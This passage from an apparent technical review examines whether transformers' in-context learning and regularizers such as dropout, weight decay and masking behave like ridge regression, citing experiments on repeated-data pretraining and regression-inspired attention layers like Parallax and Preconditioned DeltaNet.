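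Akyürek and colleagues froze a trained transformer and fitted small networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from its token vectors: $X^\top y$, which both gradient descent and ridge regression use, and the least-squares coefficients. The first became recoverable around layer 7 and the second around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. But linear probes did worse than nonlinear ones, so the transformer stores these quantities differently from the constructions. Recovering a quantity also does not show that later layers use it, and finding $X^\top y$ cannot distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression, because both need it.

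Interventions give stronger evidence. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They cut one internal connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. In models that generalized, the first attention layer attended to the previous state. The second averaged the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which gives the observed transition frequencies. In models that memorized, the second layer attended to the whole sequence and built a summary that identified the chain, and the feedforward blocks turned this summary into a forecast.

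In these networks, memorizing and generalizing are separate mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues also found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the memorizing circuit forms before the better generalizing one can. Between the two, the model generalizes for a while and then memorizes. Above the second, it apparently cannot store all the chains and keeps generalizing. A simplified model showed that the circuit used for memorizing can also generalize in some architectures, so the same estimator may have two implementations.

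Average predictions can also fail to identify the prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two coefficients and one observation, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$. A Gaussian prior leads to a posterior centred on $(0.5, 0.5)$. A prior under which many coefficients are likely to be zero leads to a posterior concentrated near $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which also average $(0.5, 0.5)$. For the query $(1, -1)$, both posteriors predict 0 on average, but the most likely outcomes are near 0 under the first and well above or below 0 under the second.

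They address this by letting the model continue the prompt many times with its own simulated data and estimating the coefficients from each continuation. The spread of these estimates approximates the model's learned posterior, and starting from an empty prompt gives its prior. For a transformer trained on sequences of zeros and ones with a uniform prior on the share of ones, the estimated prior and posterior both came close to the exact answers. The shift towards generalizing with more tasks and the later return to memorizing also appeared under this method, so neither is just a result of comparing average predictions.

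### Prior-data fitted networks and the limits of synthetic training

Prior-data fitted networks put this training method to practical use. Their developers choose a prior over datasets, generate many artificial datasets from it and train a transformer to predict held-out outcomes. The network can then take a real dataset as its prompt and return an approximate posterior predictive distribution without further training. According to Aswadi and colleagues, TabPFN, the best-known of these networks, performs best on small tables of real data.

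Kang and colleagues extend the gradient-descent constructions to these networks. They study Gaussian process regression, in which the posterior predictive is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$k^\top(G + \sigma^2I)^{-1}y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa(x_\star, x_\star) + \sigma^2 - k^\top(G + \sigma^2I)^{-1}k.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two inputs, $G$ holds the similarities among the examples and $k$ holds their similarities to the query. The mean is the kernel ridge regression prediction, and the variance needs the same calculation with $k$ in place of $y$. Attention layers can compute both in parallel by gradient steps, and the error falls exponentially in the number of layers. A final feedforward block converts the results into probabilities. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, with $\kappa(x, x') = xx'$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the forecast at 3 has mean 5,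 which is the ridge prediction from the Sherman–Morrison example, and variance 2.5.

In a test on Sacramento house prices, a trained network's predictions closely followed those of a Gaussian process, except in areas with no nearby sales. The second version of TabPFN was trained on datasets of up to 2,048 rows but remains highly competitive on datasets of up to 10,000. Later versions have 18 or 24 layers instead of 12 and are reportedly much more accurate. This is consistent with the theory that more layers let the network carry out more steps of a solver, but deeper networks can improve for many other reasons.

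For these networks, synthetic experiments study the same kind of training that produces the final model. They show that transformers can learn ridge regression and accurate posterior forecasts when they are trained only on such tasks and the tasks are varied enough. They don't show that training on text produces the same estimators, and text contains very few such prompts, according to Raventós and colleagues. There is also no agreed way to count the tasks in text, so the threshold from the regression experiments can't be used to tell whether a language model's training is varied enough.

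## Trials that remove or replace a regularizer

If early stopping or dropout acts like a penalty, it should be possible to remove it, add the penalty to the loss and retrain without changing the result. The retrained network should match the original's individual predictions as well as its overall accuracy.

Such a replacement requires a formula for the penalty, and for a large language model the available formulas are at best rough approximations. Removing a regularizer is easier but tests a looser prediction. Shrinkage adds some bias but lowers variance, so removing it should hurt when data are scarce and do little harm, or even help, when they are plentiful. Almost any account of overfitting implies this, so a success is only weak evidence for ridge regression in particular, and a failure is more informative.

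### When a deep network behaves like a linear model

The linear proofs would apply directly to a deep network if its output $f(x;\theta)$ stayed close to its first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The expansion is linear in the change of the weights, and the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ are its fixed features. The inner product of two inputs' features is called the neural tangent kernel. Training with squared error is then linear regression on these features, so early stopping has the shrinkage factors derived earlier.

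The approximation works when the weights barely need to move. For example, suppose a network with $m$ hidden units has output $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jb_jx$, and every weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$. Moving each $a_j$ by $\delta$ in the direction of $b_j$ changes the output by $\delta\sqrt m\,x$, so changing it by $x$ takes only $\delta = 1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 hidden units, each $a_j$ moves by 1%. The features for the second set of weights are $a_jx/\sqrt m$, so they also change by 1%. With four hidden units they change by 50%, and the approximation is no longer accurate.

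Training that leaves the features nearly fixed is called lazy. In feature learning, the features change, so the directions and eigenvalues in the early-stopping formulas change during training, and the proofs no longer give the penalty. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025), a study of financial forecasting, cites work in which kernel ridge regression closely approximates the predictions of trained networks in general. But a kernel computed from trained weights can describe a finished network without predicting what training will produce.

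### Estimating a hidden penalty from the final weights

Gradient matching, the method with which Rudoler and colleagues recovered the early-stopping penalty, doesn't require a linear network. It looks for a penalty whose gradient at the final weights $\theta$ cancels the remaining gradient $g$ of the loss. For a ridge penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, the best-fitting coefficient is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{g^\top(2\theta)}{\|2\theta\|^2}.$$

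Suppose the weights are $(2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(-0.4, -0.2)$. Then $\hat\lambda = 0.1$, and the penalty cancels the gradient exactly. If the gradient is $(-0.4, 0.2)$ instead, the best coefficient is 0.06, which accounts for only 36% of the gradient's squared length. A low percentage may mean that the penalty has the wrong form.

The method gave the right result in several cases where the penalty was already known. It recovered explicit penalties of moderate strength from networks trained with them, and it recovered the penalty on the loss gradient that a finite step size adds. For early stopping in linear regression, a single fitted ridge coefficient fell towards zero as training continued, closely matching the theory.

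Rudoler and colleagues also tested dropout, for which the answer was not known in advance. They trained 480 digit classifiers with three or five hidden layers and dropout rates from zero to 50%. A ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient. They then retrained ten of the networks from the same initial weights, replacing dropout with the fitted ridge penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the ridge penalty, and 97.86% without either. The networks retrained with ridge classified about 1.7% of test images differently from the originals.

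The fitted penalty coefficients were only about $10^{-9}$. All the networks classified every training image correctly, which left very little gradient to match, so retraining with the fitted penalty was almost the same as retraining without a penalty. The trial therefore shows that the ridge penalty estimated from the final weights does not reproduce dropout's benefit. A much stronger ridge penalty, tuned on held-out images, might have done better, and so might dropout's own data-dependent penalty.

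### What ridge theory predicts for language models

Language-model training minimizes the average loss per token, so the best penalty has to be expressed on that scale. For the sum of squared errors it is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of a coefficient. Suppose a signal of fixed total variance $\tau^2$ is spread evenly over $p$ coefficients, so that each has variance $\tau^2/p$. Dividing the loss by the number of observations $n$ then gives

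$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n}.$$

Chen, Kelly and Malamud give the same formula. It implies that the best penalty falls as fresh data accumulate and rises with the number of parameters. Repeated text does not count towards $n$, because copying a dataset leaves the average loss unchanged and adds no information. The best penalty for eight passes over a billion tokens is therefore the one for a billion tokens.

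The number of passes still matters, because a short run is already regularized by early stopping. With penalty $\lambda$ and training time $t$, gradient descent keeps the following fraction of the least-squares coefficient in a direction with eigenvalue $s$:

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\Big(1 - e^{-t(s+\lambda)}\Big).$$

Let $s = 1$ and $\lambda^* = 1$, so the best fraction is one half. At $t = 0.69$, stopping early gives this fraction with no penalty. At $t = 1$ the best penalty is about 0.6, and at $t = 3$ it is 0.995. The best penalty rises with the number of passes and levels off at $\lambda^*$.

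These predictions concern a ridge penalty, but most language-model training uses a variant of weight decay. The standard optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size and separately shrinks the weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Because AdamW rescales the gradient but not the shrinkage, the decay acts like a different ridge penalty for each weight. A decay coefficient of 0.1 is therefore not equivalent to a ridge penalty of 0.1, and experiments can test only the direction and rough size of the predicted changes.

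### Dropout with fresh and repeated text

Dropout at a fixed rate should be a poor choice when text is plentiful, because its bias does not shrink as data accumulate. Practitioners moved away from dropout before anyone carefully tested the change. GPT-2 and BERT used dropout rates of 10%, while the reports on the later Llama models mention no dropout.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, compared language models trained with and without dropout in a single pass through the text. They trained BERT-base, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt. They offer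 no theoretical explanation for these results.

The same dropout rate can help or hurt depending on the amount of training text. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in the *STLM Engineering Report*, trained models of about 50 million parameters with and without 10% dropout. On Simple English Wikipedia, a small corpus that the models overfitted, dropout lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.26 to 1.88. On a much larger web corpus, it raised perplexity from 2.29 to 2.34. Fading dropout out early in training lowered perplexity on the web corpus slightly, to 2.26, in contrast to the result for early dropout in the Pythia and BERT models. Switching it off abruptly gave 2.33.

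*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed the total number of training tokens and reduced the number of distinct ones, so the models trained on the same text more often. Heavy dropout hurt performance when repetition was low but greatly reduced the damage from high repetition. No regularizer fully made up for the missing text.

Their experiments also bear on the role of $p/n$. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which contain multiple subnetworks and use only a few for each token. With 80 million active parameters, ordinary models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm, but the performance of mixtures began to decline at four. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those inactive on any given token. This agrees in direction with ridge theory, since the total determines how many coefficients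 must be estimated from the data.

Other kinds of noise show the same reversal. *BPE-dropout* randomly varies how words split into tokens, so a repeated text is tokenized differently on each pass. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that in models with 45 million parameters, BPE-dropout raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one pass and lowered it by 0.154 after 16. The prediction about when to regularize therefore holds for several methods, including some for which nobody has derived a ridge penalty.

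### Weight decay when text is scarce

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to get the most from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together. The last column of this table is their learning rate times their weight decay, which is the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights at the peak learning rate.

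| Parameters | Learning rate | Weight decay | Passes | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.32% |

The best coefficient was about 30 times the usual value in the two largest models and 8 to 16 times in the others. With the coefficient tuned this way, larger models were always better. Kim and colleagues connect this to the regression-theory result that a well-chosen penalty removes double descent, so adding parameters no longer hurts.

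The largest models have four times the decay coefficient of the smallest, but their weights shrink only a third more per step because their learning rate is lower. This makes the increase in regularization with model size less clear. The table also rules out lazy training around the initial weights, where the expansion is accurate, because a shrinkage of 0.32% per step would reduce those weights to 4% of their original size after 1,000 steps.

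A more quantitative test comes from Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes, with 30 to 398 million parameters and 25 to 400 million distinct tokens. For $U$ distinct tokens, $N$ parameters and $R$ passes, their fitted rule for the best weight decay is

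$$108\;U^{-0.87}\,N^{0.40}\,R^{0.66}.$$

All three effects have the direction that ridge theory predicts. The exponent on distinct tokens is close to the predicted $-1$, so halving the text raises the best weight decay by 83%, compared with 100% in the theory. The match is poor for model size, where doubling the parameters raises the best decay by 32% instead of 100%. The best decay also keeps rising with the number of passes in the fitted rule, whereas the theory predicts that it levels off. The rule gave nearly optimal settings for a 398-million-parameter model trained for 32 passes over 100 million tokens, after being refitted to runs that used at most a sixteenth as much computation.

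*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds that repetition calls for stronger decay, up to 1.6 in a 30-million-parameter model, but that the effect is greatest in small models. The amount of text explains most of the apparent disagreement about model size. The paper compares models at the same number of tokens per parameter, so its larger models also read more distinct text. The rule of Baron and colleagues implies that the best decay falls by about 70% when a model grows from 30 to 370 million parameters at a fixed ratio.

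Two results limit the scope of the prediction. Jha and colleagues found no measurable effect of weight decay when training data was repeated, but they tested only values from 0.05 to 0.4, well below the best values in the table. They cite a 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues in which increasing weight decay tenfold reduced a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70% at high repetition but raised the loss in single-pass training.

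The more serious exception comes from Min (2026), *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Min trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of one billion tokens and also tuned the batch size, the number of text sequences used in each training step. The best batch size was 64, far smaller than usual. For the largest model, it gave a loss of 2.977, compared with 3.124 for a batch size of 512. With a batch size of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 was best after one pass and stayed best after more passes. With a batch size of 512, tuning the weight decay still mattered.

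Min's likely explanation is that small batches make the gradients noisier, which regularizes the model and reduces the need for weight decay. Small batches also take more steps per pass through the data, so at an equal learning rate, training with batches of 64 would shrink the weights eight times as much per pass as training with batches of 512. Either way, the best decay coefficient depends on the rest of the training recipe as well as on the parameters and the data.

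Rearranging documents into new sequences on every pass lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.064 with the larger batch, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 with the smaller one. Extra variation seems to help less when a small batch already makes the gradients noisy.

### Masking inputs on top of weight decay

If weight decay and dropout supplied the same penalty, a model with well-tuned decay should gain nothing from random deletions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a method close to dropout on the inputs. Their masked-input regularization adds a second loss to ordinary training. The model predicts each next token once from the intact text $x$ and once from a copy $\tilde x$ in which a special symbol replaces random tokens:

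$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde x).$$

The baseline already had tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes. On 100 million distinct tokens, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. It helped at every model size and for all five random seeds, but the average reduction was only 0.006 at 72 million parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also improved on six of eight measures of performance on other tasks, gaining 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. With 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, masking helped as much as having an estimated 1.3 times as much text.

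Masking saves data but not computation, because each masked text requires a second pass through the network. But the baseline had already reached its best number of passes over the data, so spending the extra computation on more repetition would not have closed the gap.

The result fits the theory of dropout better than that of plain ridge. Deleting inputs penalizes a model for relying on particular combinations of words, while weight decay penalizes large weights regardless of the text. Xu and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which each text has a part that generalizes and a part that identifies only that text. With ordinary training, a model can memorize the identifying part. Masking makes this memorization less reliable, and the predicted benefit of masking grows with model capacity, as the observed benefit did in the experiments.

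Their study also shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate a regularizer's effect. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, and earlier work had found that they beat ordinary language models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257 million parameters and a weight decay of 0.1, getting losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. Stronger weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model, so most of the apparent advantage of masking had come from too little weight decay in the ordinary model.

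### Why averaging models helps further

An ensemble trains several models with different random seeds and averages their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss of a single model with tuned weight decay would approach 3.43 as the model grew. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already did better, and they estimated that its loss would approach 3.34 as more models were added. Training the members with less weight decay and more passes over the data lowered that estimated limit to 3.27.

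The arithmetic of bias and variance explains why members need less decay. Suppose a coefficient $\beta$ has an estimate with variance $v_d$ from the choice of data and $v_s$ from the random seed. Averaging $K$ models that share the data reduces only the seed variance. If each model keeps a fraction $s$ of the estimate, the expected squared error is

$$(1-s)^2\beta^2 + s^2\Big(v_d + \frac{v_s}{K}\Big).$$

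With $\beta = 2$, $v_d = 1$ and $v_s = 3$, a single model does best at $s = 0.5$, where its error is 2. Averaging many models with that $s$ lowers the error to 1.25, but a large ensemble does best at $s = 0.8$, where its error is 0.8. Tuning $s$ for a single model and then using it for an ensemble therefore shrinks too much.

But plain ridge regression has no seed variance. Its objective has a single minimum, so every copy fully trained on the same features would make identical predictions, and averaging them would change nothing. Different initial weights could still give a linearized network different features. However, Kim and colleagues found that changing only the order of the data gave most of the benefit of averaging. They suggest that each network learns some of the useful features and misses others, an explanation that depends on feature learning.

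Baron and colleagues included the number of models in their forecasts of loss and found that ensembles became worthwhile once the amount of computation was large relative to the amount of text. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, with a moderate amount of computation, and the loss rose when more was used. Tuned settings and ensembling brought the loss below 3.20 with ten times the computation. An ensemble takes more computation to run than a single model, but Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

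### Weight decay as control of the learning rate

The successful predictions about weight decay do not show that it works like ridge regression. In linear regression, smaller coefficients mean smaller predictions. But a transformer repeatedly rescales its internal vectors to a standard size, so doubling many of its weight matrices barely changes its output. Shrinking such a matrix makes the next training step larger relative to the weights, without making the function simpler.

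The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the output doesn't depend on the length of a weight matrix $W$, and each step adds a change of length $\eta u$ at a right angle to it, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With weight decay $\lambda$, the squared length after one step is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|W\|^2 + \eta^2u^2.$$

The length settles where shrinkage and growth balance, at about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2 = \eta^2u^2$. The relative change per step is then

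$$\frac{\eta u}{\|W\|} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 3.2 increases the relative change in the weights at each step from 1.4% to 8%. Without decay, the weights keep growing, and each step has less and less effect.

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model with weight decay of 0.1, then trained another without decay. They adjusted the second run's learning rate so that its ratio to the length of the weights, the effective learning rate, matched the first run. The two losses differed by an average of 0.0048 over training, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference from changing only the random seed. A learning-rate schedule can therefore replace weight decay in this setting, whereas replacing dropout with a ridge penalty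 did not produce a comparable match.

Letting the weights grow faster late in training also improved on a run with decay of 0.3. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small weights are beneficial in themselves. That idea also fits poorly with the fact that weight decay lowers the final loss when fresh text is abundant, since ridge theory predicts that the best penalty is then close to zero.

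Two other trials support this. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) reports that fixing the length of each weight matrix, instead of applying weight decay, gave better results under one common learning-rate schedule and worse results under another. It attributes the reversal to the effective learning rate. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) used strong decay for only the first 10% of training in 162-million-parameter models. The loss on web text was 0.035 lower than with weak decay throughout when the strong decay ended, and 0.013 lower at the end of training. A ridge penalty affects the final solution only while it is part of the objective, and in a linear model its influence would fade after its removal. Nearly two-thirds of the gain did fade, but the rest suggests that the early decay changed the course of training.

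The evidence for the learning-rate explanation is also limited. It concerns the loss, and models with matching losses can differ in their weights and in their performance on other tasks. The losses matched less closely without certain normalization layers. The main comparisons also do not involve heavily repeated text, where the best weight decay is unusually large and training loss can keep falling while the loss on new text rises. A higher effective learning rate might reduce overfitting there by making training noisier, much as small batches seem to.

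Ridge-like shrinkage may still matter in the final layer, where the size of the weights directly affects the model's confidence. Min made the final layer share its weights with the token embedding layer. With sharing alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.971, and adding weight decay to the shared weights lowered it to 2.946. A more decisive experiment would compare strong and weak decay on heavily repeated text at matched effective learning rates. If the runs overfit equally, a ridge penalty would explain little of weight decay's effect on overfitting.

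### How far the trials are from the largest runs

Min's models have up to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on at most three billion distinct tokens. Jha and colleagues trained models with one billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total, on about 20 billion tokens, counting repeats. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, but Min considers a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, about 47 times the parameters and 3,300 times the text of the largest settings Min tested. Training it to nearly its best loss with small batches could take more than 20 years. A developer who needed the model sooner would have to use larger batches, and the best weight decay may be different for those.

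Baron and colleagues' rule is also unlikely to hold at that scale. For four passes over 10 trillion tokens, it puts the best weight decay at about 0.00003, far below the usual 0.1. If weight decay mainly controls the effective learning rate when text is plentiful, its best value need not keep falling as the ridge prediction implies.

Large runs may also repeat text less evenly than these experiments do. GPT-3 made 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia text and less than one over its main web text. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated scientific text or computer code with fresh web text, the damage was mostly limited to the repeated kind of text unless it made up at least half the mixture. A single ridge penalty based on the total number of distinct tokens cannot represent this difference between repeated and fresh text.

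## Trials of layers designed from regression theory

If an attention layer performs regression on its keys and values, a statistically better regression should make a better layer. Since Wang and colleagues proposed the test-time regression framework in 2025, researchers have tested this idea on softmax attention and on recurrent layers such as DeltaNet.

A higher benchmark score shows that regression theory is a good source of designs, but not that regression explains why the layer works. The gain could also come from extra parameters, more computation or a more flexible way of combining tokens. Researchers can test the explanation by varying how well the layer fits its keys and values and checking whether performance rises and falls with the fit.

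### Fitting a line instead of an average

Kernel regression is biased when most of the keys near a query lie on one side of it. Suppose the values are $v_i = f(k_i)$ for a smooth function $f$ of one variable, and the normalized weights are $p_i$. Replacing $f$ by its tangent at the query $q$ gives an error of about

$$f'(q)\Big(\sum_i p_ik_i - q\Big).$$

In the middle of the data, the errors from keys on either side of the query roughly cancel. At the edge, the keys all lie on one side, so the average key differs from the query and the error remains.

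The standard remedy in statistics is to fit a line around each query instead of a constant. *Local Linear Attention* turns this into a layer that finds the $b$ and $W$ that minimize

$$\sum_i w_i\|v_i - b - W(k_i - q)\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

and returns $b$, the height of the line at the query. With $\lambda = 0$ the slope $W$ removes the error above, and only the curvature of $f$ causes bias.

In a small example, the query is at 0 and the keys are at 0, 1 and 2, with values 1, 3 and 5 and kernel weights 4, 2 and 1. The values lie on the line $1 + 2k$, so the correct answer is 1, but kernel regression returns 2.14. Local linear regression returns exactly 1 by giving the values weights of 0.92, 0.15 and −0.08. Softmax attention cannot produce the negative weight. With $\lambda = 6$ the answer is 1.71, and it approaches 2.14 as $\lambda$ grows.

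*Local Linear Attention* proves that with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the squared error of local linear regression falls at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. The error of kernel regression can fall no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ if the function is steep enough at the edge. The difference is small for keys of realistic size. In 64 dimensions, a thousand times more data would reduce the first bound by 33% and the second by 27%.

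The layer also has to solve a separate system of $d$ equations for every query. Even with an iterative solver, which keeps memory use manageable, this takes much more computation than softmax attention. The 2025 paper includes no experiments that train language models.

Local linear attention did well on synthetic tasks. In one test without learned parameters, the values followed a different linear function of the keys in each segment of a 1,024-token sequence. A single exact linear regression did best until the function first changed, and local linear attention did best afterwards. This task particularly suits a local linear fit. In small trained models, the layer also beat softmax attention, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet at recalling paired tokens. It only equalled softmax attention at tracking items through a series of swaps. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on the fact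 that a better estimator adds only a fixed number of computational steps.

### Parallax: a learned vector in place of the solver

Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, brought the idea to language models by giving up the exact solution. They first rewrite the local linear prediction as a correction to softmax attention:

$$o_{\text{softmax}} - (1+\eta)\,C\rho^\star.$$

Here $C$ is the covariance between values and keys under the softmax weights, and $\rho^\star$ solves the query's system of equations. The factor $\eta$ enlarges the correction when the query is far from the average key. In the example above, the correction is 1.14.

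Parallax keeps $C$ but sets $\eta$ to zero and replaces $\rho^\star$ with $W_Rx$, where $x$ is the token's vector and $W_R$ is a learned matrix. This removes the slow and numerically delicate solver, but the layer no longer necessarily solves the regression that motivated it.

The trials used models with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 79 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 157 billion tokens. The main runs used Muon, an optimizer that rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions have equal strength. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on nine tests of language understanding and knowledge.

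| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.6 billion | 26.32 | 53.67 |
| Transformer | 0.6 billion | 23.43 | 54.54 |
| Transformer with Parallax's parameter count | 0.6 billion | 23.36 | 54.90 |
| Parallax with the transformer's attention computation | 0.6 billion | 22.49 | 55.79 |
| Parallax | 0.6 billion | 22.25 | 55.99 |
| Transformer | 1.7 billion | 18.11 | 61.43 |
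| Parallax | 1.7 billion | 17.08 | 62.45 |

The two matched models make it unlikely that extra parameters or computation explain the gain. But most of the gain disappeared when Zuo and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter models with AdamW. Parallax then lowered perplexity only from 25.30 to 25.01 and raised accuracy from 52.61% to 52.68%. With a different learning-rate schedule, Parallax was less accurate than the transformer. In models with an added gate that could weaken the correction, training with AdamW reduced the gate's value to about 0.26, while training with Muon opened the gate.

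Statistical theory does not predict this, because kernel regression has the same bias at the edge of the data whichever optimizer trained the network. The benefit of Parallax depends on whether training finds a useful $W_R$. It would not depend on this if the layer computed $\rho^\star$.

The learned correction also seems too large to be a bias correction. Under Muon, it reached more than eight times the size of the softmax output in the deepest layers, and the weights on individual values ranged from about −40 to 40. Parallax may have learned a second, more flexible way to combine values. The analysis of the trained models measures how well $W_Rx$ lines up with the main directions of $C$, but measuring how well it agrees with $\rho^\star$ would be a more relevant test. Parallax is therefore a good argument for using regression theory to design layers, but weak evidence that attention works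 by regression.

### Better solvers for recurrent layers

The delta rule corrects the layer's memory along the newest key, which also changes what the memory returns for every overlapping key. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* proves that changing the direction of the correction makes it exact. Let $P$ be the inverse of $\lambda I + \sum_i k_ik_i^\top$, summed over the earlier keys. If the layer multiplies its prediction error by

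$$\frac{Pk_t}{1 + k_t^\top Pk_t}$$

instead of by $\beta_tk_t$, its memory after every token is the ridge solution for all the pairs so far. The proof uses the Sherman–Morrison formula.

In the earlier two-key example, the delta rule's second update changed the answer for the first key from 1 to 2.44. With a tiny $\lambda$, the exact update instead multiplies the same error of 2.4 by $(0, 1.25)$, which is perpendicular to the first key. The memory becomes $(1, 3)$ and returns both values correctly.

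Updating $P$ one token at a time is too slow for training on modern chips. A layer called MesaNet, which performs ridge regression over all past pairs, instead uses an iterative solver that can be numerically unstable. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* keeps only a running sum of squares for each entry of the keys, which slows training by about 10%. It also limits how far the layer can rescale each entry, and a range of one half to two is narrow enough to guarantee stability. An exact inverse can require much larger adjustments, so the layer moves only part of the way from the delta rule to least squares.

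The table shows the effect of this change on Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The smaller models were trained on 15 billion tokens and the larger ones on 50 billion.

| Base layer | Parameters | Perplexity | Commonsense accuracy (%) | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 340 million | 27.08 → 26.86 | 48.86 → 49.96 | 24.77 → 26.17 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 billion | 18.05 → 18.01 | 55.44 → 56.38 | 33.87 → 34.99 |
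| Kimi Delta Attention | 1 billion | 17.95 → 17.82 | 55.43 → 56.64 | 34.55 → 34.88 |

The gains are consistent but small. They could matter in practice because released models already use delta-rule layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released in 2025, uses three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every softmax layer. These layers have a fixed-size memory, which makes them attractive for long texts whatever the reason they work, so their use in Kimi Linear is not evidence for the regression account.

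Solving the regression more accurately does not help with every task. In Zuo and colleagues' tests of two-layer models, MesaNet recalled 99.8% of stored associations, compared with 92.0% for Gated DeltaNet. On copying selected tokens, however, MesaNet scored 56.8% and Gated DeltaNet 93.9%.

*OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a separate step size for each entry of the key while the model reads. At 340 million parameters, this raised recall from 15.0% to 19.8% for DeltaNet and from 15.4% to 18.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Zhou, Li and colleagues then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version that can also forget old step sizes, using 100 billion tokens. After each update, 26.5% of the squared error on the new pair remained, compared with 43.2% in DeltaNet. Yet perplexity improved only from 14.28 to 14.22, and recall from 26.0% to 26.6%.

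The measurement covers only the pair that the layer has just stored, so it doesn't show that a better regression failed to make a better model. For a key of length 1, the delta rule multiplies that pair's squared error by $(1-\beta_t)^2$, so setting $\beta_t = 1$ would make the measured ratio zero even if the update ruined the answers for other keys. The error over all stored pairs would measure the regression better, and it may not have improved.

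### Changing the model or the data

Regression theory also suggests changes other than a better solver. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single linear regression with several. The layer updates them by online expectation–maximization, a classical method that, for each new pair, gives the largest updates to the regressions that predict it best. In a synthetic test, this layer imitated a softmax attention head more closely than DeltaNet did at every memory size tested.

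*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) instead loosens the link to regression. The delta rule uses one number, $\beta_t$, to set both how much of the old prediction to erase and how much of the new value to write. The new layer sets these amounts separately, with one set of gates for the entries of the key and another for the entries of the value. Its update is no longer an ordinary gradient step on the squared error of the original key-value pair.

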